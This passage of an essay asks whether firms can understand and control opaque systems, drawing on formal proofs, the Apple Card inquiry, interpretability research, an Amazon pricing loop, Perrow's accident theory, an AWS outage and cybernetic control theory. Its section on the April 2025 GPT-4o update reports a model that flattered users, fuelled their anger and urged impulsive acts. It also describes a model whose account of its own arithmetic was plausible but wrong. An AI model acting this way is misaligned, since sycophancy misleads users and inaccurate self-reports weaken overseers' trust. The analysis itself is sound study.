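These results count against premise 2. Hardly anyone could trace how Claude came up with a proof, but nobody needs to, because Rocq rejects any proof with an invalid step. An opaque system can therefore produce results that people have good reason to trust. The libraries were written before the project, so Desai's problem of evaluating systems that weren't built for it can be at least partly solved, though Claude had to patch some of the libraries first.

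The proofs cover only programs that run as a single thread on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. They do not rule out faults that arise when two threads interfere with each other or when real hardware departs from the model. They also do not rule out wrong answers that cause no crash, so a library that unpacks a file into the wrong contents still counts as exiting normally under the theorem.

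To catch that sort of error, someone has to know what the program is supposed to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests how much this knowledge helps. Researchers gave a Claude model the source code of programs containing 21 known logic bugs, which are violations of rules that depend on a program's purpose. The model rediscovered 11 of them by reviewing the code and eight by writing informal arguments for the code's correctness. When the researchers also stated the rule that each bug violated, the same two methods found 20 and 21, respectively. Newer Claude models could recall most of the older bugs from training, which may have inflated the results without the rule, so the true benefit of knowing the rule could be larger.

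Professional software verifiers report the same difficulty. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specifying and modelling what the software should do. Metz adds in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

The main obstacle to proving that a learned model works correctly is often the lack of a specification, because a proof has to show that the software meets a stated requirement. A lender might prove that its software never pays out more than the daily cap, but it has no comparable way to prove that the software lends to the right people.

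### A bank that could explain its decisions

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the new Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference, and he blamed a "black box" algorithm. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which made the card's credit decisions, reviewed both couples' files again and within days raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

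According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department's staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed complainants and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's launch to the first complaints. They used regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes with each factor, such as income or credit score, when the others stay fixed. If the bank had treated women worse than men with the same financial records, such an analysis should have shown it. It showed similar outcomes for women and men with equivalent credit characteristics, and no violation of the fair lending laws.

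The department also asked the bank to explain its decisions on everyone who had complained to the regulator. In each case the bank could name the factors responsible, such as income, debt, credit score or missed payments, and the decisions appeared to fit its written credit policy. Spouses who shared their finances often had quite different credit records, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

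The regulator nonetheless criticised the launch. Applicants got little explanation of their credit terms, since the law requires one only when a lender refuses credit, and they had to wait six months to appeal. The bank seemed unprepared for its complex model to surprise people, and launch deadlines had made this worse. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) defines transparency as having enough information for a particular audience and purpose. By that standard, the bank was transparent to a regulator looking for illegal discrimination but not to a customer wondering about her credit limit.

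Naming factors does not quite explain a mechanism, and a bank could in theory pick respectable factors after the fact, as a loan officer might. The regression makes this less likely because it tested the pattern across all the applicants, not just the bank's account of a few. But it compared people with equivalent credit characteristics, so it could not reveal unfairness in the credit scores themselves, and the department warned that past discrimination can shape those characteristics.

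The bank also showed some ability to predict and test its system. In June 2020 it began giving certain rejected applicants a list of steps, such as reducing their debts, that would get them approved, and nearly 5,000 people had been approved this way by the time of the report. A lender can make that promise only if it knows how its system will respond or is ready to overrule it. Earlier, the bank had tried using some applicants' history of buying Apple devices to judge creditworthiness, but stopped when it found this did not improve accuracy. The inquiry shows that at least one large firm could explain a complex credit model to a regulator, so premise 2 is not true of every such system.

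### How far researchers can explain language models

A credit model takes a fixed list of inputs and returns a credit decision, whereas a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude, takes almost any text and returns more text. A language model has no single purpose, so a firm has to measure its reliability task by task, and any set of tests covers only a small fraction of what users may type.

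Explaining even one answer takes a lot of work. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's smaller models, produced some of its answers. They built an approximate copy of the model from parts that are easier to label and mapped which parts influenced which. When the prompt called for the capital of the state containing Dallas, parts that represented Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the Texas step helped cause the original answer. But the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a person needed a few hours to interpret the results for prompts of a few dozen words.

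A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be plausible but wrong. The same researchers had the model add 36 and 59, and found that one pathway roughly estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, its answer instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers tried to make models easier to understand by training small language models in which nearly all the connections had a weight of zero. They could then isolate the few connections that, for example, made a model close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. This supports Kroll's view that inscrutability is partly a choice, but such models need far more computing power than ordinary ones to perform equally well. Late in 2025, Google DeepMind's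 interpretability team announced that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards more practical problems.

Laboratories have also worked on proving which model gave an answer, which is a separate problem from explaining the answer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that produces a cryptographic proof that a specific language model generated a specific reply. Without a tool like this, an outside evaluator cannot confirm that customers are using the model it tested, so the test results may not apply to the product. Anthropic does not promise that the tool's paper, formal protocol and running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand. In tests, generating proofs took about 72 times as much processing as ordinary use of the same model, so for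 now a firm would probably prove only a sample of its replies.

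## How sensible parts can produce a harmful whole

Premise 3 is that well-designed parts do not guarantee a well-behaved whole. The price of one book on Amazon is a small and unusually clear example. In spring 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab tried to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91.

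In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes reloading the book's page until he could see how two sellers set their prices. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Eisen guessed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. He thought bordeebook probably had no copy and would have to buy one elsewhere if someone ordered it, so its price had to cover that cost. Some buyers might pay the extra because bordeebook had far more customer ratings.

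Either rule makes commercial sense alone. To see what they do together, suppose bordeebook is asking P. Profnath moves to 0.9983P, and bordeebook then moves to

1.270589 × 0.9983 × P ≈ 1.268P

The price therefore rises by almost 27% per cycle. Eisen did not see the start, but if bordeebook had begun at $100, its price would have passed $1,000 after 10 cycles and $23 million after 52. At one cycle a day, 52 cycles take about seven and a half weeks. The real price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18.

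Prices keep rising whenever the product of the two sellers' factors is above 1, and fall towards zero when it is below 1. The same rule holds for more sellers, using the product of all their factors. A ceiling in either seller's rule would have stopped the climb, as would a link to a price outside the loop. For example, if bordeebook had marked up the cheapest used copy instead of profnath's price, it would have asked about $45 and profnath would have settled a few cents lower.

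Each seller knew its own factor and could see the other's price, but not the other's rule. Testing the software on a list of past prices would probably have revealed nothing, because past prices do not react to new ones. Against a competitor who stays at $100, profnath's rule gives $99.83 every day. But Eisen worked out both factors within days from public prices, and either seller could have done the same had anyone looked, so opacity was hardly the obstacle. Someone eventually noticed, and profnath's price fell to $106.23, which bordeebook marked up to $134.97. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, however, found the price back at $237.19 on April 23, so perhaps whoever reset it had left the rules alone.

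### Perrow's two dimensions

Anyone who has both rules can understand the book loop with one multiplication. Larger systems are harder to understand. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) quotes Herbert Simon's 1962 definition of a complex system as one with many parts that interact in such a way that inferring the whole from the parts and their laws is "not a trivial matter". On this definition the inference is hard but not impossible, so we also need to know when it is hard enough to be dangerous.

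Charles Perrow, the sociologist whose theory of accidents resembles premise 3, tried to answer that, starting with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal* attributes the accident to four failures. Three were of things that had failed before, and the fourth was of a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the core melted. The rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

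Perrow sorted systems along two dimensions, the first of which is how their parts interact. Interactions are linear when they follow a sequence that operators expect and can see, as on an assembly line, where a stoppage in the middle has predictable effects at the end. They are complex when parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or immediately understand. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can spread between stages that look unconnected. Feedback loops, shared components and indirect measurements also add complexity.

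The other dimension is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order and there is little slack, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. A loosely coupled system allows delays and substitutions. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a stand-in for an absent teacher or retract a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so people understand what is happening when it gives way but cannot stop it.

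A system with both complex interactions and tight coupling is liable to what Perrow called a normal accident. Small failures combine in a way the operators don't understand, and the damage spreads before they can work it out. Perrow called these accidents normal because the possibility is built into the system, but he expected them to be rare because the necessary conditions must all coincide.

The theory also implies that such a system is hard to manage. Tight coupling requires central command, because only the people at the top can see the whole system and there is no time for discussion. But complex interactions require local judgment, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an unusual combination of small faults. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both at once and saw no clear solution short of an expensive redesign.

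The booksellers' loop had feedback but very loose coupling, with hours between moves. Trading programs may respond to each other within millionths of a second. Min and Borch (2022) argue in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* that automated markets have both of Perrow's properties. Their main example is the Flash Crash, the sudden market plunge of May 2010.

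### How a safety device can cause an accident

Perrow was also pessimistic about the obvious remedy of adding backups and alarms, because every added device is one more part that can fail and interact with the others. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, partly melting the core.

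Backups also protect less than expected when they can fail for the same reason as the part they back up. Suppose a plant has a pump and an identical backup, and each fails on 1 in 100 of the occasions when it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on 1 occasion in 10,000. But if a shared cause, such as a flood, also disables both on 1 occasion in 1,000, the plant is without a pump on about 1 occasion in 900, roughly 11 times as often.

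People who believe the simple sum may take more risks. Each joint in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s boosters had a spare rubber O-ring behind the first. According to Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, confidence in the spare ring helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather. The first ring's failure then led to the failure of the second.

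Leveson and her co-authors, who are mostly engineers, agree with Perrow about backups but think he generalized too far from them. Backups are among the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safe. Designers can instead replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove needless complexity, or separate parts so that a fault in one cannot spread to the next. Shaping plugs so that each fits only the right socket prevents wiring errors without adding new ways to fail. Protection also doesn't always depend on foreseeing the cause. Dulac and colleagues point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way the ship might sink.

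Perrow accepted some of this. He noted that the jet engine is simpler than the piston engine it replaced, and that narrow routes and rules for keeping aircraft apart had loosened the coupling of air traffic. If engineers can move a system out of the dangerous category, its accidents are inevitable only while its owners keep the design. This weakens the strong version of the argument, but loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, so a firm with competitors may not want one.

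### Problems with measuring complexity

Testing the theory requires rating systems for complexity and coupling without looking at their accident records, then comparing the ratings with those records. Perrow instead rated whole industries, largely by judgment. In a footnote quoted by Leveson and colleagues, he admitted that he may have inferred some of the ratings from a rough idea of how often accidents happened. If so, the finding that complex and tightly coupled systems have more accidents would be partly circular.

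Even with that advantage, the ratings predict poorly. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are both in Perrow's most dangerous category, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and commercial flying is very safe. Mining, which he rated as fairly linear, has always been dangerous. Leveson and her co-authors think the theory confuses how likely a failure is with how much harm it can do. A teddy bear factory could be as complicated as an oil refinery and still contain very little that could explode. They also object that two plants in the same industry may have quite different designs.

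Perrow does cite some evidence for his theory. A study of the petroleum industry by Wolf and Berniker measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and, he says, supported the theory. This is the right sort of test, but it covers only one industry.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins is harsher. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he argues that the theory covers only a tiny class of accidents, has badly defined concepts and offers little to policymakers. In *Issues in safety science*, he concludes that it "fails to explain any real accident". That would include Three Mile Island, Perrow's founding case, which Hopkins (2001) re-examines in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* Perrow had observed that people at all levels of the company running the plant did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He thought that an accident would have happened eventually even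 if they had, but a single plant where people apparently did not try very hard cannot show this.

Perrow agreed that most accidents have ordinary causes. He wrote that Bhopal, Chernobyl, *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which all came after his 1984 book, were not truly system accidents because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each. He took the same view of the 2008 financial crisis, even though others had used his theory to explain it. In *The meltdown was not an accident*, Perrow (2010) grants that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled but blames key people who knew what risks they were imposing on their firms, clients and society. He thought complexity and coupling only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive. A firm that calls its failure a normal accident therefore needs to show that nobody inside it foresaw the danger.

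Premise 3 does not depend on Perrow's theory, because it does not require anything to break. When the legs of NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded during the descent, they sent brief false signals, which engineers had expected. The landing software took the signals to mean that the craft had touched down and shut off the engines while it was still in the air. Leveson and her co-authors conclude that the legs, the software and the engines all met their specifications, but that the designers had failed to consider how the legs and software would interact. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that applies safety science to AI, likewise treats safety as a property of the whole system. The two booksellers' programs were also reliable, since they applied their factors correctly to the last cent.

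### Organisations that rarely fail

Another group of researchers began with organisations that run dangerous technology for long periods with few serious accidents, such as air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. In the version that Min and Borch summarise, these high-reliability organisations share five practices:

- They hunt for small failures and report them.
- They resist simple explanations of what went wrong.
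- They pay close attention to how the work is actually going.
- They prepare to recover from errors as well as to prevent them.
- In a crisis they let whoever knows most decide, whatever that person's rank.

On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

This seems to directly answer both Perrow and the strong version of the argument, but Perrow's critics also criticize his rivals. They argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. Carriers in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. If these systems are loosely coupled, their record fits Perrow's theory quite well. The sailor's authority also works because it can only move the system towards a state that is nearly always safe. A pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy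 airport, though, may meet another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

Researchers also selected organisations with good records and described what they did, without checking whether organisations with bad records did the same. The selected organisations had nearly complete technical knowledge of their operations, and their technology changed slowly. Most were public bodies without competitors. A company that retrains its models every few weeks and races its rivals to release them has none of these advantages. The five practices may still help such a company, but the evidence from the carriers can't establish how much.

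Min and Borch, who did fieldwork at the trading firm Tyler Capital, recommend the practices to trading firms but warn that they can make a market less stable. A firm protects itself if its program stops trading when prices look suspicious, but if many firms do this at the same moment, hardly anyone is left to trade with. The booksellers are a milder example, because however careful profnath had been, it could not have controlled bordeebook's factor.

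### The race that emptied an address

The Surfing Complexity blog post *Normal incidents* (2023) says that other theories have superseded Perrow's but that the idea of a normal incident is still useful. Cloud computing is a good area in which to test the idea because one company designs all the parts and sometimes publishes a detailed account when they fail.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other firms. Late on October 19, 2025, its customers in the Northern Virginia region lost access to DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. The outage interrupted Amazon's own video streaming and crippled the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

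The trouble began in the domain name system (DNS), which works as the internet's address book and turns the name of a service into the numerical addresses of actual machines. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so AWS updates them automatically. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that one program, the Planner, regularly draws up a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently in separate locations. Each one looks for new plans and applies them, so that updates continue even if one copy fails. On that night the following happened:

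1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had been right at the start but was now out of date.
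4. The second Enactor, having finished its round, ran a routine clean-up of very old plans. It deleted the one that the delayed Enactor had just put into force.

The address now pointed to no machines. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair the records by hand. They identified the DNS fault in 50 minutes and restored the records at 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the outage began. But some customers had problems for almost 12 more hours.

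### Why the recovery took longer than the repair

The longest delays were in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Its management software holds a lease on each physical machine and must check in with the machine every few minutes to keep the lease. These checks use DynamoDB, so leases gradually ran out overnight while DynamoDB was down. EC2 could not place new virtual servers on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew the missing leases across the whole region. There were so many that the requests expired before it could complete them, and it then queued new attempts.

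This can go on indefinitely. Suppose, for illustration, that the software handles 10,000 requests a minute and each request expires after five minutes. A queue of 30,000 clears in three minutes. With a queue of 100,000, the first half succeeds and the other 50,000 requests expire. Their replacements line up behind the expired requests, which take another five minutes to clear. By then the replacements have expired too, so the software keeps processing requests at full speed without completing any in time. The backlog sustains itself only above a certain size, whereas the book price would have climbed from any starting point.

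AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other fixes, its engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting the management machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

The next backlog was in delivering the network settings that new virtual servers need. Some servers went into use before their settings arrived, so automatic health checks failed on healthy machines, withdrew them from service and put them back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the checking system, which then triggered an automatic failover that removed more working capacity. Engineers fixed the immediate problem at 9:36 by turning the failover off.

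Much of this fits Perrow's description. AWS ran several Enactors for safety, but the race could not have happened with only one. The health checks and failover, also safety measures, removed working machines. The customer support site moved to another region, as planned for a regional failure, but a subsystem that holds account data then began returning invalid responses, which locked out legitimate customers. The designers had arranged for the site to bypass that subsystem if it failed to respond, but not if it returned a wrong response.

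A follower of Hopkins would reply that the cause was ordinary. Programmers have long known that the result of a check can become outdated before the program acts on it. The Enactor could have checked again just before writing, or the clean-up could have been programmed not to delete a plan in force. AWS blames a "latent defect", which suggests that at least one part was badly designed.

This reply exposes a weakness in premise 3. After any accident, an investigator can redescribe a bad interaction as a defect in one of the parts, so that well-designed parts never produce a bad whole. The premise is testable only if "well-designed" is defined before the accident, for instance as each part meeting its own specification and passing its own tests. The Mars lander clearly meets that definition. The AWS case probably does too, since the Enactors had worked for some time and the race condition required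 an unlikely coincidence of delays, but AWS has not published the specification.

The fault did not put the system permanently beyond control. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use them, though the copies fell out of sync with Northern Virginia. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also promised to cap how much capacity a load balancer (a machine that spreads requests among servers) can remove during a failover, and to test recovery from mass lease failure. The cap should limit the damage from bad health checks, whatever causes them. A richer or more cautious firm might have taken these measures earlier, so the outage supports the weak version of the argument better than the strong one. Even so, AWS had not taken them despite its experience.

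### A flattering model

Sensible parts can combine badly inside a single learned model, as they did when, in April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

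OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them on things like correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

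OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers can show how changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the old signals score a flattering answer 10 points below a frank one, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 4 points. The frank answer still leads by 6 points after any one change and by 2 after any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 2, and training begins to push the model toward flattery. Someone who tested the changes one at a time, or even in pairs, would not see this reversal.

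OpenAI did test the combined model. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, as one would expect if it flattered them. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results and launched anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

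Combining the parts probably produced the fault, but it reached users because OpenAI was not measuring it and gave too little weight to the people who had noticed something. By the standards of high-reliability research, the company failed to defer to expertise. It has since said that such impressions can block a launch even when the measurements look good, and it has promised to add tests for sycophancy. Those tests will help with sycophancy, but the next unwanted trait may again be one that nobody has thought to measure, and OpenAI concedes that its evaluations will not catch everything.

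OpenAI corrected the problem fairly quickly. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions by Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In Perrow's terms the coupling was loose, at least for the company, because it had kept the old model and could return all its users to it. Restoring the old model could not undo what users had already done on the new model's encouragement that weekend.

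## Control: steering, limiting and stopping

Control covers at least three abilities: steering a system, limiting it and stopping it. A firm may have some of these without the others. OpenAI failed to give one of its models the character it wanted, and the model flattered users, but the company was able to withdraw it within days.

Steering means bringing a system to a chosen result and holding it there despite disturbances. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), in *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, define control in this sense, as "maintenance of a goal by active compensation of perturbations". A lender steers if it targets a 5% default rate and adjusts its cut-off to hold that rate as the economy changes. Limiting means keeping a quantity within bounds without choosing its exact value, as the lender's daily cap does. Stopping means bringing the system to a state where it does nothing further.

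Steering and stopping are separate forms of control. A loaded oil tanker responds to its rudder but needs several kilometres to stop, while a car with good brakes and a jammed steering wheel can stop quickly but can't be steered.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, give an exact definition of regulation that fits limiting well. It starts with a set of good states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25°C. A thermostat is a good regulator if this set contains at least one group of states that the thermostat and room together never leave once they are in it. The definition requires regulation to work from only some starting point, so a firm may keep a system within limits on ordinary days and be unable to bring it back after a large enough shock. At AWS, for example, the queue of expired leases would have cleared by itself had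 it been small.

Stopping a system requires a safe state to stop it in. The lender has one because applications can wait until Monday. A trading firm that halts its program still owns whatever the program has bought, and the price may fall while staff decide what to do. Someone also has to know when to stop, which was Wiener's point about the patient with ataxia.

### The rider and the forecaster

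A rider can take a horse over a fence without knowing how its heart or nerves work. The rider knows how this horse responds to the reins and the leg, and roughly when it will refuse. That knowledge lets the rider predict only the effects of their own signals. A farmer who wants to keep the horse in a field needs to know even less, as long as the fence is higher than the horse can jump.

A weather forecaster, by contrast, can explain a storm by pressure, temperature and moisture, and can often predict where it will be in two days, but she cannot change its course. Knowing more would not help, because she has no tool powerful enough to move it. Similarly, a firm may understand the programs other firms run in its market but be unable to control them.

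A firm therefore needs some understanding to control a system, but not the kind that opacity directly rules out. It must know roughly what its interventions will do and how soon in order to steer the system, but to limit the system it needs only to be sure that the system cannot get around the barrier. Premise 2, which concerns predicting and explaining the system's outputs, could be true of a firm that has both kinds of knowledge.

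### Having enough responses

A controller also needs enough different actions to choose from. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, expressed this in the 1950s as the law of requisite variety, which states that only variety in the responses can reduce the variety that disturbances would otherwise cause in the outcomes. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2019) gives the example of a system that must respond differently to each of 100 situations but has only 10 possible actions, so it cannot succeed in all of them. Even with 100 actions, it might choose the wrong ones.

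Suppose a room should stay at 20°C. Depending on the weather, it would lose 0, 5, 10 or 15 degrees without heating, and a heater has four settings that add the same amounts. The resulting temperatures are:

| Loss from the weather | Heater off | Low (+5) | Medium (+10) | High (+15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

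With all four settings, an owner who knows the weather can get 20 degrees in every row, but not with only "off" and "low". The four temperatures in each column are all different, so one setting can give a particular temperature in only one kind of weather, and two settings can give it in at most two. The owner will therefore get at least two different temperatures across the four rows, such as 20 in the two milder rows and 10 in the two colder ones.

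Ashby also put the law in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. When n possibilities are equally likely, their entropy H is log₂ n, so four equally likely kinds of weather have 2 bits and two equally likely settings have 1. If a fixed response would let all the variety of the disturbances through, as each column does here, then

H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses)

At least 1 bit of uncertainty remains, equivalent to two equally likely temperatures. This bound is higher if the regulator responds partly at random, and lower if something passive, such as insulation, absorbs part of the disturbance first. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference page, subtracts a further term K for such buffering.

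The law limits the variety of outcomes, not how bad they are. A room that is always at 5 degrees has an entropy of zero, but it is too cold. The owner of the two-setting heater might also prefer 20, 20, 15 and 10 degrees to 20, 20, 10 and 10, because the first set is closer to the target even though it has more variety.

A controller needs fewer responses when its target is wider. If any temperature from 10 to 20 degrees is acceptable, "off" and "low" are enough for all four kinds of weather. This is partly why limiting is easier than steering. The lender can enforce the daily cap with a single response, even if it receives millions of different applications, because any total below the cap is acceptable. Stopping also takes only one response, provided the stopped state is safe whatever has gone wrong.

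Dewhurst (1991) objects in *The Status of Requisite Variety* that Ashby's law is a limited tautology, and that people who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook ways of designing a controller. Ashby would have accepted some of this, since he held that the law didn't depend on experiment and was about which arrangements are possible in a table. But the table often doesn't describe a real firm. For example, an engineer can respond to hundreds of different faults in the same way, by restarting the server. A learned model has far more possible outputs than its owner has responses, but to conclude that the owner can't control it, one also has to show that the outputs call for different responses.

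Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam add that a system must match the variety of its environment at every scale where it must respond. A large central organisation may be good at delivering the same vaccine to nearly everyone but bad at managing individual patients' cases. Similarly, the daily cap limits the lender's total exposure but does not help an applicant the model has wrongly refused.

### Whether a good regulator needs a model

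In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) thought they had proved that whoever regulates a system successfully, and as simply as possible, must have a model of it. If they were right, controlling a system this way would require some understanding of it.

In their set-up, S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response, and the two together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as small as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a rule

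R = h(S)

so that it always makes the same response to the same state.

For the proof, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B, and that A is at least as likely as B overall. The regulator could then make the first response slightly more often in that state and the second slightly less. This would make the probabilities of the outcomes more unequal and so reduce their entropy, which is impossible if the regulator was already optimal. All its responses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can use just one of them without changing the outcome.

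Conant and Ashby concluded that anyone designing a regulator must now make a model, and that a brain must model its environment. They conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, but called these unnecessarily complex.

The trouble is that h can be any function. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golfer on ground that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. The golfer can hold the putter at 63 degrees every time. Because a constant is a function of anything, including the location of the hole, that angle counts as a "model" of where the hole is. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 blog post, John Wentworth adds that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state. A regulator that merely copied the state would also pass as a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025),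 a paper on how to define a world model, says the theorem depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in practice.

Control theorists have a stricter version, the internal model principle, which requires different states of the outside world to correspond to different states of the controller. Thobani argues that this is still too weak, because a bicycle's suspension spring meets the requirement. The height of the ground determines the spring's length, but the spring doesn't predict the road. Thobani would keep the word "model" for something that makes predictions an agent can use.

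Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator in their sense has a model, but only in the sense that an outside observer can attribute one to it. In their example, an observer can consistently treat a doorstop as always believing that the door is in one of the positions where it should be. This belief is trivial because it never changes. A detective who rules out suspects as clues come in has beliefs that change with the evidence, so attributing them is informative. Both count as good regulators, so the theorem does not establish how much a particular regulator has to know.

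Wentworth identifies conditions under which a real model is necessary. The regulator must make the best possible decisions, receive information at more than one time, and store as little of it as it can. Later information must also be able to change the task in so many ways that any difference in the regulator's beliefs about the system might matter. It then has to store the equivalent of a full set of probabilities for the system's state. An engineer who writes a short handover note for the night shift is in roughly this position. She doesn't know which fault will occur, so the most useful note describes the condition of the system. A firm probably needs something like this to steer a system through many unforeseen situations, but it doesn't need it just to enforce a cap.

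Even where a model is necessary, no employee has to understand it. The lender's software might adjust the cut-off very well using a model that nobody at the firm can read. The firm would then be steering its defaults with an opaque model, so the theorem does not justify inferring a lack of control from a lack of understanding.

### Correcting too late

Conant and Ashby also distinguish regulators by how they detect a disturbance. When a cow's blood cools, its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when icy air blows past the cow, nerves in the skin detect it, and the cow's temperature rises without falling first. A regulator that responds only to error can never be perfect, because it needs some error to act on. A lender that tightens its rules only after borrowers default is a regulator of this kind.

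The waiting does more damage if the controller corrects strongly. Suppose a trading program holds 100 shares more than it should. Let x be the error and k the strength of the correction, so that at every step the program trades to remove k times the current error:

next x = current x − k × current x

With k = 1.2, the program overcorrects by a fifth each time. It sells 120 shares, which leaves it 20 short, then buys 24, and so on. The errors are 100, −20, 4 and −0.8, and soon become negligible. Any k between 0 and 2 would eventually get rid of the error.

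Now suppose that the report of the firm's holdings arrives one step late, so the program removes k times the previous step's error:

next x = current x − k × previous x

If the error was 100 at the first two steps and k is still 1.2, the errors are

100, 100, −20, −140, −116, 52, 191

By the third step the program is 20 shares short, but its report still shows 100 too many, so it sells another 120. Later it keeps buying long after it should have stopped. The swings double in size about every eight steps. The rule is the same sensible one as before, and its arithmetic is correct at every step, but it does harm because it acts on stale information.

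If reports arrive one step late, the errors die out only if k is below 1. At k = 0.5, they go 100, 100, 50, 0, −25, −25, −12.5, 0. If reports arrive two steps late, k has to be below about 0.62, and if they arrive ten steps late, below about 0.15. A firm with slow information should therefore correct gently, but gentle corrections take longer, and a fast failure may not leave enough time. Tight coupling, in Perrow's sense, makes this worse. If the program starts trading a thousand times as often, a report that was one step late becomes a thousand steps late, although the delay in seconds is the same.

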